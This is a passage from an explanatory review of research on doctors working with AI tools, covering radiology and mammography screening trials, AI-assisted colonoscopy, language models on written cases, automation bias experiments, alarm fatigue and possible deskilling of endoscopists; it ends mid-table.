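Most of those experiments predate today's generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 peer-reviewed papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the comparisons included a measurement of the AI alone, and in these the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The new studies hardly overlap with the old ones, so they are a fairly independent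 confirmation. However, AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand.

In the 2026 analysis, combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. The researchers treat this as a lead for future experiments, because the studies that divided the work may also differ from the others in other ways. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, the person saw the AI's answer to the whole problem and then made the final decision, as a radiologist usually does.

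### Why a more accurate reader did not help radiologists

A person who has information the machine lacks should benefit from its advice even when the machine is more accurate overall. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) tested this with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 patients. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that estimates the probability of a disease from the X-ray alone. The researchers had the radiologists read the X-rays on their own, with the AI's estimates, with the patient's clinical history, or with both.

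The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. It can clarify an ambiguous image. A white patch on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pneumonia, and therefore pus, more likely.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but access to its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists moved their own estimates towards the AI's, and they did better with its help when it was confident and worse when it was uncertain. Access to the clinical history did improve their accuracy.

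Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' estimates with those of an ideal reasoner who had the same information, and found two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading, which on its own would only have reduced the benefit of the AI. The more damaging mistake was to treat the AI's estimate as separate evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just read.

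Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the X-ray. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI also gives odds of 3 to 1. If the two estimates were independent, the radiologist could multiply the odds to get 9 to 1, or 90%. But if both estimates are based on the same shadow, the AI has added almost nothing and the odds should stay close to 3 to 1. A radiologist who multiplies them anyway becomes more certain after learning almost nothing new.

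Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to both together. Many more would go to both if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. The experiment has limits. The radiologists had seen only 50 practice examples of the AI's output. Because many chest conditions have no definitive test, the correct answer was the average opinion of five chest specialists. These specialists saw the clinical history, which may have made it easier for radiologists who also saw it to agree with them.

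### Breast screening with AI

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, so an AI can take over part of the reading instead of advising on every case. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard double reading or reading with AI. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the software scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also used the software to help detect cancers.

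Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut the number of readings by 44%. Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, since some may never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. A programme that finds dangerous cancers earlier should have fewer interval cancers.

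*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 under standard reading, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial's designers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher than under standard reading, and the top of the confidence interval was within that margin. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of all cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard reading, and 98.5% of healthy women in both groups correctly got a clear result.

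These results compare radiologists who had an AI with radiologists who did not. MASAI had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it cannot show whether radiologists with an AI do better than the AI alone. It shows that one or two radiologists with an AI can do at least as well as two without one, with far less work. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

PRAIM, a larger German study, gives more detail about individual overrides. Radiologists at 12 screening sites could choose, for each woman, whether to read her mammograms with AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023. The software marked 57% of them as normal. For the most suspicious mammograms, it showed a "safety net" alert only if the radiologist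 had already judged them unsuspicious.

The software's safety net appeared for 2,233 women, and radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of them. This led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 diagnoses of cancer. Radiologists also recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the software had marked as normal, and 20 of these women had cancer.

Those overrides of a normal result led to about 95 recalls for every cancer found, so by accuracy alone they were a failure. Whether they were worthwhile depends on how much anxiety and extra testing one early diagnosis justifies. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the mammograms marked as normal, recalls would have been 15% lower than with standard reading, and the programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers. With radiologists reading everything, it found 17.6% more, or 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women compared with 5.7 under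 standard reading.

PRAIM was not a randomised trial, and the way radiologists used the software distorted the comparison. Some used the AI viewer to read mammograms the AI had marked as normal and their usual software for the rest, so more of the women with cancer ended up in the group without AI. Before the researchers corrected for this statistically, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that does not always become dangerous. Follow-up was too short to count interval cancers, so the study cannot show how many cancers the radiologists and the software both missed.

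### Colonoscopy with AI

A machine cannot yet carry out a colonoscopy by itself, so the trials compare endoscopists with and without detection software, which draws a box around a possible growth on the live video. The trials usually measure the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one precancerous growth.

Early trials of AI-assisted colonoscopy found large gains in the adenoma detection rate (ADR). Sánchez cites one with 685 patients, in which the ADR rose from 40.4% to 54.8%, and another with 1,058, in which it rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. A 2024 meta-analysis of 43 randomised trials also found a higher ADR with AI. But heise online's *Colonoscopy study* reports that the analysts rated the quality of this evidence as very low and saw signs of publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results more readily than negative ones.

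The EndoMind trial found no clear gain from using detection software during colonoscopy. It compared 452 patients examined with the software and 462 examined without it in five German private practices between November 2021 and November 2022, according to ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026). The adenoma detection rate was 34.5% with the software and 32.9% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.656). Each of the ten endoscopists had more than ten years' experience and had performed more than 10,000 colonoscopies.

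A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −5 to +8 percentage points, so the trial is evidence against gains of 9 to 14 points like those in the early trials, but not against a gain of two or three. The researchers designed the trial to detect a gain of nine points, and estimated that they would have needed more than 6,000 patients in each group to confirm one as small as they observed.

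They also suggest that skilled endoscopists left the software little to add. That is plausible but cannot be the whole explanation, because the endoscopists in the trial that reached 54.8% had a higher ADR without AI than the German endoscopists did. Differences between patients, or extra care by endoscopists who knew the software was on, may also have contributed.

Even software that recognised growths perfectly could mark only those the camera shows, and folds in the bowel wall can hide some. The software therefore depends on the endoscopist to steer the tip of the endoscope, flatten the folds with air or water, and withdraw slowly enough to see behind them.

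### Models against doctors on written cases

Doctors also use language models, which can reason about a whole case from its description. Some now match or beat doctors on written cases. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports that in a 2026 Harvard-led study, OpenAI's o1-preview matched or outperformed trained physicians in emergency triage scenarios, in choosing tests and in managing cases. OpenAI released that model in September 2024, so current models may well do better.

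*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a larger gap between machine and doctors. A system from Microsoft researchers correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. But the journal chooses unusual cases, and the doctors were generalists who could not search the internet or ask a colleague as they would in practice. The researchers were also testing their own company's product.

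Doctors who use a strong model can still do worse than the model alone. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors scored 74% on written cases without GPT-4 and 76% when they could consult it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Access to the model therefore gained doctors only 2 of a possible 18 percentage points. They may have rejected correct suggestions or asked it poor questions, but it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone. GPT-4 is now an old model, and this was the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found.

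All these comparisons start after someone has examined the patient. A written case contains the findings that a doctor noticed, considered relevant and wrote down. It may list crackles at the base of the left lung as a fact, although physicians who examine the same patient often disagree about such signs. It may omit that the patient sits differently from last month, a change GPs named as a reason to suspect cancer. The reader cannot press the abdomen again, watch the response to a small amount of fluid, or notice that the patient answered a little too slowly.

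A model working alone on a written case relies on bedside work that a person has already done. The tests show that models can reason very well from such evidence, but not whether they could have gathered it, or how a doctor who has seen the patient compares with a model that has read the notes. Bedside evidence can also mislead, as when a GP's gut feeling turns out to be a false alarm, so the doctor's advantage depends on how reliable the particular observation is.

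### Knowing something the machine does not

Complementarity requires information about the individual case. If a person knows only that the machine is right 90% of the time and their own judgement is right 80% of the time, the best policy is always to follow the machine, and joint accuracy is then 90%. To do better, the person needs a way to tell which cases the machine gets wrong. This can come from information that the machine never received, such as a smell or a patient's usual manner, or from a better reading of the information that both have, as with the bird images.

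The person must also know when that information matters. Suppose a machine is right about 98% of 10,000 patients, so it makes 200 errors. A nurse notices sudden confusion, which the machine's data do not show, in 100 patients, and the machine is wrong about 80 of them. If she overrides it only for those 100, she corrects 80 errors and introduces 20, so joint accuracy rises to 98.6%. Suppose she also overrides it for 300 other patients who make her vaguely uneasy, and it is wrong about 60 of them. She has then corrected 140 of the machine's 200 errors but introduced 260 new ones, so joint accuracy falls to 96.8%, below that of the machine alone.

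Her unease was vague but informative. The machine was wrong about one in five of the patients who made her uneasy, ten times its usual rate, so she would have done better to examine them again before deciding whether to override it.

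## How often do practitioners accept wrong machine advice, and why?

A person can improve on a machine's answers only by correcting some of its errors. Researchers test this by planting errors in the advice and counting how many people accept. Doctors in recent experiments accepted a third or more of the planted errors, and those with long experience accepted fewer, but still many. One explanation is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself.

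### Errors of commission and omission

Acting on wrong advice is an error of commission. For example, a radiologist might recall a healthy woman for tests because software marked a harmless shadow. Missing something because the machine did not flag it is an error of omission, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task. All the students had gauges, which the researchers told them were always accurate, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students with the aid took that action about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

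Professional pilots make the same errors. In a simulator study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues showed airline pilots a false message that an engine was on fire. The pilots shut the engine down although its other readings were normal. Many later remembered supporting signs that the simulator had never displayed. Telling people to check other evidence may therefore not be enough, because the machine's message can affect what they see or remember seeing.

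### Why people check less

The best-known account of these errors is Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments. Researchers had treated automation bias separately from complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the others compete with the automated one for attention.

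A nurse with six patients may use a risk score that is right 98% of the time. If she checks every score against the patient, 49 checks in 50 confirm it. At two minutes a check, she spends an average of 100 minutes for each error she could find, and her other patients need that time. So she checks less often, and because usually nothing goes wrong, the next check seems even less necessary. When the score is eventually wrong, she misses the error because she has not visited the patient.

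She also learns at once when a check was unnecessary, but may never learn that she accepted a wrong score. By Kahneman and Klein's standard for reliable intuition, she is in a poor position to learn how much checking is enough.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are as prone to these effects as novices, and that neither practice nor instruction reliably prevents them. Their account suggests why. Telling a nurse that the machine sometimes errs does not help her identify which patient it is wrong about. Experience with patients makes her better at spotting a mistake when she checks, but after long use of a reliable machine she comes to expect that checks will rarely find one. That expectation is strongest just before the machine's first failure. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied that first failure in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*.

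Other researchers doubt that inattention explains so much. Alberdi (2009) argued that complacency often seems the natural explanation when the real cause is how people make difficult decisions under uncertainty. On this view, the details of the case, the person's skill and the computer's design all affect how much the person uses its output.

A radiologist who is unsure about a faint shadow has good reason to take the software's result into account. Suppose the software marks 90% of cancers and 10% of healthy breasts. If she puts the chance of cancer at 50% and no mark appears, the chance falls to 10%, and she may reasonably let the shadow pass. If it is a cancer, she has made an error of omission by following a policy that is right nine times in ten. One accepted error therefore does not prove that someone relied on the machine too much, because that depends on how the same habit works out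 over many cases.

A radiologist who accepts wrong advice without examining the image needs a reason to look, while one who examines it carefully and is still swayed needs a better idea of how reliable the software's result is.

### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

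| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, corrected over twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones. They were also less likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, scoring 1.2 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 4.0 for inexperienced readers. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch said it was surprising that even highly experienced radiologists were affected.

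The table also contains evidence of under-reliance, as all three groups miscategorised about a fifth of the mammograms for which the suggestion was right. Combining the two columns gives an overall accuracy across the 40 mammograms of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists and 71% for the very experienced ones. The supposed AI got 70% right, so the very experienced radiologists did about as well as the suggestions alone.

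The experiment had no group reading without suggestions, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so it cannot show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged anyway. Difficult images may explain some of the 60-point gap among inexperienced readers, but probably not all of it.

Later work with smaller errors found a lower rate. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 examinations without AI, and again with it at least a month later. The researchers changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026), the radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw it before deciding.

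The radiologists did nearly the same when they had already read the mammogram themselves, changing their first judgement towards the altered advice in 61 of another 180 cases (33.9%). Because they had looked at the image before seeing any advice, misplaced attention cannot fully explain their mistakes. Some must have given the machine's opinion too much weight compared with their own, which is consistent with Alberdi's argument.

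The two least experienced radiologists followed altered advice in 41.7% of the cases in which they saw it first (25 cases), and the two most experienced in 30.0% (18 cases). With only four people, this is weak evidence by itself, but Dratsch found a larger difference in the same direction. Heatmaps of the areas behind the AI's recommendation roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed altered advice, although explanations have not helped consistently in other studies.

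### Cancers that the software did not mark

Errors of omission may be harder to avoid. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten mammogram readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI, then the same cases six weeks later with commercial software from Lunit. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it wrongly marked.

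The readers' median sensitivity for the 14 cancers that the AI missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Wrong marks did not cause the same harm. For the 14 healthy women with wrong marks, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it.

*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes one of these women. The software marked three areas on her mammogram and gave them suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had wanted to recall her when they read without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. A mark also directs readers to a particular area, which they can examine and judge harmless, whereas nothing directs them to a cancer the software misses.

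The eye-tracking results fit this explanation, but the differences are small. For the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without. An earlier study led by Jessie Gommers found a larger pattern of the same kind. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists with AI support spent more time on areas the software had marked, spent less on the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. Moving attention towards the marks therefore helps when the marks are right and causes errors of omission when a cancer lies elsewhere.

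Taib's readers always used AI in the second round, and they may have become less willing to recall women by then. That would also explain why they found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women in these cases. A group that read the cases twice without AI would have shown how much of the change came from the software.

The mix of cases also made the software a worse guide than it would be in practice. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers (35%) and left only six of the 20 healthy women unmarked (30%). A reader could learn almost nothing from its failure to mark a cancer, but may have been reassured by it out of habit from ordinary work.

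In routine screening, the loss from such errors can be smaller than the gain from correct marks. If software misses 10 of every 100 cancers and readers' detection of those 10 falls from 71% to 39%, readers find about three fewer cancers. The programme still detects more cancers overall if the software helps readers find four more among the other 90. This is consistent with the MASAI trial, in which screening with AI detected a larger share of all cancers than standard reading.

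### Trained doctors with a language model

The advice in these studies was a category or a mark on an image, but a language model can give a doctor a fluent explanation of a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of such advice in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

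Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT running GPT-4o. The researchers gave 22 doctors the recommendations unmodified. For the other 22, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

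Three doctors graded the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Doctors who received error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

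On the final diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted gap of 18.3 percentage points (interval 10.0 to 26.6). The scores include partial credit, so they are not the percentage of diagnoses that were correct. According to MedPath, a register of trials, a doctor earned 18 points for the best diagnosis, nine for a reasonable alternative and none for a wrong one.

Only half the cases in the second group contained errors, so the average understates the effect of wrong advice. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the altered ones was about 28 points.

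The trial shows that doctors can still follow wrong advice after 20 hours of training. It had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. Because the errors were inserted, the trial also did not measure how often GPT-4o makes mistakes on its own, and newer models have since replaced GPT-4o. Qazi and colleagues later tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

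Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source harms reasoning. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also be misled, and nobody would call that automation bias. The objection is strong because every doctor in the trial received advice from the same AI. The comparison shows that wrong advice gave worse results than right advice, but not that doctors were more willing to accept the errors because they came from a machine.

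A third group could settle this if its members read the same flawed recommendations but believed that a human specialist had written them. If they did as badly as the doctors who believed the advice came from ChatGPT, the problem would be misleading advice in general. If they did better, the belief that a machine wrote the advice would be part of the cause. A fourth group with no advice would also help. The 84.9% came from doctors who had correct advice, so it is unclear how much of the gap is harm from bad advice and how much is the missing benefit of good advice.

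Susanne Gaube, Harini Suresh and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison with other material in *Do as AI say*. They gave 265 doctors chest X-rays with diagnostic advice written by human experts, some of it labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate whichever label it carried. The radiologists among them rated the advice as lower in quality when they believed an AI had produced it. These results support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although the advice was short and doctors' opinions of AI may have changed since 2021.

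*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them much less accurate than they were without help. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, much as van Voorst saw in the Estonian laboratory.

Even if doctors treat a machine's advice as they would a colleague's, the machine's errors can mislead more of them. A colleague with a mistaken idea misleads the few doctors who ask, but a model with a systematic error can give the same wrong answer in every hospital that uses it. A second doctor who consults the same model will not provide an independent check.

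### Rejecting advice that is right

Under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance, partly because it leaves less evidence. If a doctor follows a wrong recommendation and the patient is harmed, an investigator can find the recommendation in the record. If she dismisses a correct one, it may never come up again, and the case looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine gained little from access to GPT-4, although the model did far better alone. These doctors had the opposite problem to those in Qazi's trial. This may be partly because Goh's doctors had to work out what to ask the model, while Qazi's had its recommendations ready to read. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026)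 reports that a later trial of GPT-4 in patient care tasks found a modest improvement.

People can also judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make errors became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. A doctor who remembers a machine badly misreading an ECG may dismiss its many correct readings.

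Pilots under-rely on machines even where the rules forbid it. In 2007, James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported how crews near Boston had responded when the collision-avoidance system TCAS told them to climb. The pilots responded as quickly and firmly as the system's calculations assume in only about 13% of cases. They moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently in about 63%, and in the opposite direction in about 24%. Some had probably seen the other aircraft, or thought they had, and judged the command unnecessary. Two aircraft that come close enough to trigger a command usually miss each other anyway, so most pilots who ignore one land safely, and experience then seems to confirm that ignoring it was sensible.

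### Why most alarms are false

Doctors and pilots often have reason to doubt warnings, because most of them are false. As with the Flemish doctors' gut feelings, this can be true even of a good warning system. Suppose a system watches for a complication that affects 2% of patients. It raises an alarm for 80% of patients who have the complication (its sensitivity) and raises none for 90% of those who do not (its specificity). About 86% of its alarms will be false.

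Among 1,000 patients, 20 have the complication, and the system raises an alarm for 16 of them. It also raises an alarm for 98 (10%) of the other 980. Only 16 of the 114 alarms (14%) are therefore true, so a nurse who answers every alarm finds nothing wrong about six times out of seven.

| System, per 1,000 patients | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
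| 2% affected, sensitivity 80%, specificity 90% | 16 | 98 | 14% | 4 |
| Sensitivity raised to 100% | 20 | 98 | 17% | 0 |
| Specificity raised to 99% | 16 | 10 | 62% | 4 |
| 10% affected, as on a sicker ward | 80 | 90 | 47% | 20 |

Even perfect sensitivity barely improves the share of alarms that are true, because healthy patients produce nearly all the alarms. Better specificity improves it greatly, but designers usually have to accept more missed cases. A designer who would rather have 98 false alarms than miss one more patient may be making a sound choice for each patient separately, but the false alarms worsen how staff respond to later ones.

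In laboratory work published in 1995, James Bliss and colleagues found that many people answer alarms roughly as often as the alarms are true. A nurse who did this with the first system in the table, and could not tell which alarms were true, would answer one alarm in seven and reach only two or three of the 16 patients in danger.

In a study published in 2014, Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded the monitors of 461 intensive-care patients in San Francisco for 31 days and counted about 187 audible alarms per bed per day. They reviewed more than 12,000 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false. In 2015, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues reported on video recordings of nurses in a children's hospital, where about 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on the ward required no action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm the more such alarms they had received in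 the previous two hours.

Staff call this alarm fatigue, although habit may not be the only reason the nurses were slow, since a nurse whose patients set off many alarms is probably busier. The delay can still be fatal. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of them ended in death. Hospitals report these incidents voluntarily, so the true number was probably higher.

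Doctors are sometimes right to dismiss a warning. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. When Karen Nanji and colleagues examined overrides in American outpatient clinics in 2014, they judged about half to be appropriate. Many alerts warned of interactions that the doctor already knew about and had allowed for. Hospitals can easily measure the override rate, but it is therefore a poor guide to safety unless someone also checks whether the overrides were right.

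Mistaking a true warning for a false one can be fatal. In May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia approached Mount Salak in cloud, and the terrain warning system issued a warning to pull up. According to the Indonesian investigators, the captain assumed that the system's map data were faulty and switched the system off. The aircraft hit the mountain, killing all 45 people on board. The investigators estimated that the crew could have avoided the crash if they had acted within 24 seconds of the first warning.

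Frequent false alarms do not always have this effect. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied American air traffic controllers whose computers warned them of aircraft getting too close. Almost half the warnings were false, but the researchers found no sign that this made controllers slower or less likely to respond to true ones. Controllers have the aircraft on radar, so they can check a warning within seconds and have often already noticed the conflict. A nurse may have to walk down a corridor to check an alarm. False alarms probably do least damage where checking is quick. This would also explain why hospital staff kept assessing TREWS alerts although they confirmed sepsis in fewer than half of them.

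### What written cases cannot show

Most of the experiments with planted errors use images or written cases. Every doctor then gets the same problem, the researchers know the right answer, and the wrong advice harms nobody. But a doctor who doubts the machine's answer has no patient to examine, so written cases may exaggerate how often doctors accept wrong advice.

These studies may also understate how often practitioners accept wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency where several tasks compete for attention, but the doctors in Qazi's study had more than 12 uninterrupted minutes for each case. An emergency doctor with ten people waiting has more reason to accept a plausible answer. She may also see the machine's suggestion before she meets the patient, and then look mainly for signs of the suggested disease. She would still gather evidence by touch and sight, but the suggestion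 would have influenced which evidence she looked for.

The error rates in the experiments are artificial too. Dratsch's supposed AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and Qazi's altered advice was wrong in half. A deployed system should err much less often. Fewer errors put fewer patients at risk, but they also give users more reason to trust the system and less practice at catching its mistakes, so users may accept a larger share of the errors that remain. Multiplying a hospital system's error rate by the 36% from Pesapane's experiment would therefore give an unreliable estimate of harm. Pesapane and colleagues say that their results do not estimate how often this happens in real screening.

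*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a randomised trial with real patients, offers some reassurance. It compared consultations in which specialists had help from a chatbot, PreA, with consultations in which they did not. A computer did little better than chance at telling the two groups apart from the doctors' notes, and the researchers found no significant differences in the recorded history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is good evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's text wholesale, but weaker evidence that they would have caught its mistakes, because the researchers planted no errors and notes can also look alike when the chatbot and the doctor agree.

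Researchers could hardly give doctors false advice about real patients, since this would put the patients at risk. They can instead use actors to play patients in simulated consultations, where a wrong suggestion does no harm and the doctor can still ask questions and carry out an examination. Although actors can describe chest pain convincingly, they cannot reproduce physical signs such as grey, clammy skin or crackles at the base of a lung.

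## Do practitioners lose skills, or never gain them, when a machine does part of the work?

Researchers can learn whether a practitioner's skill has weakened only by observing them work without the machine, and they have seldom done so. Sánchez reviewed research on AI and clinical reasoning and found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study. It compared Polish endoscopists before and after their clinics introduced software that detects polyps, the growths from which most bowel cancers develop. Studies from Japan and Norway have found no lasting loss of skill.

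Colonoscopy suits this question because an endoscopist can work with the software one day and without it the next, and the adenoma detection rate (ADR) is a standard measure of performance in both cases.

### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

Four Polish centres introduced the AI software in November and December 2021 as part of a randomised trial. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared these unaided colonoscopies with those from roughly the three months before the software arrived. It left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after that, when the doctors were still getting used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies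 and had an average of about 28 years' experience.

Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, such as bleeding or weight loss, the odds ratio was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89), which would lower a 28.4% detection rate to about 21.5%.

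Other measures changed less. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy went from 0.54 to 0.43, but chance could explain the difference. The number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to turn into cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. The confidence interval allows for a change of about half in either direction, so this is only weak reassurance. The doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight afterwards.

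Although the study was part of a randomised trial, it was not a randomised test of deskilling. The trial randomised the days on which the software ran, not which doctors used it. All the patients in the "before" group came earlier, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the detection rate.

With the software on, the doctors found adenomas, which are mostly not cancers, in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%). That rate was higher than on unaided days in the same period, though the difference could be due to chance, and lower than the same doctors' rate before the software arrived. People also misread this result. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Allan Tucker, a professor of artificial intelligence, said the paper indicated that AI still spots more cancers overall.

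### What else changed that winter

Patients in the later group were slightly younger than those in the earlier one (a median age of 59, compared with 62), and more of them were men (45%, compared with 38%). The doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones, so having more younger patients lowers the detection rate, while having more men should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but they recorded age only as under 60 or 60 and over, so any age shift within those two bands went uncorrected. They also did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thought some distortion probably remained after the adjustment, and noted that Budzyń and colleagues' paper does not make clear whether every later patient was assigned to the unaided group by chance.

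Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies that qualified for the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, another expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggested that this increase could have tired or rushed the doctors. But the extra patients partly filled appointments that screening had left empty, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the number of qualifying colonoscopies. A more important problem is probably that the waiting-list patients may have differed from earlier patients in unrecorded ways.

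The doctors' adenoma detection rate was below 28.4% whether the software was on or off. Fewer adenomas among the later patients could explain this, but so could deskilling if the software made up only part of the loss.

The falls also varied greatly between the centres.

| Centre | ADR before AI | Unaided ADR after AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
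| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

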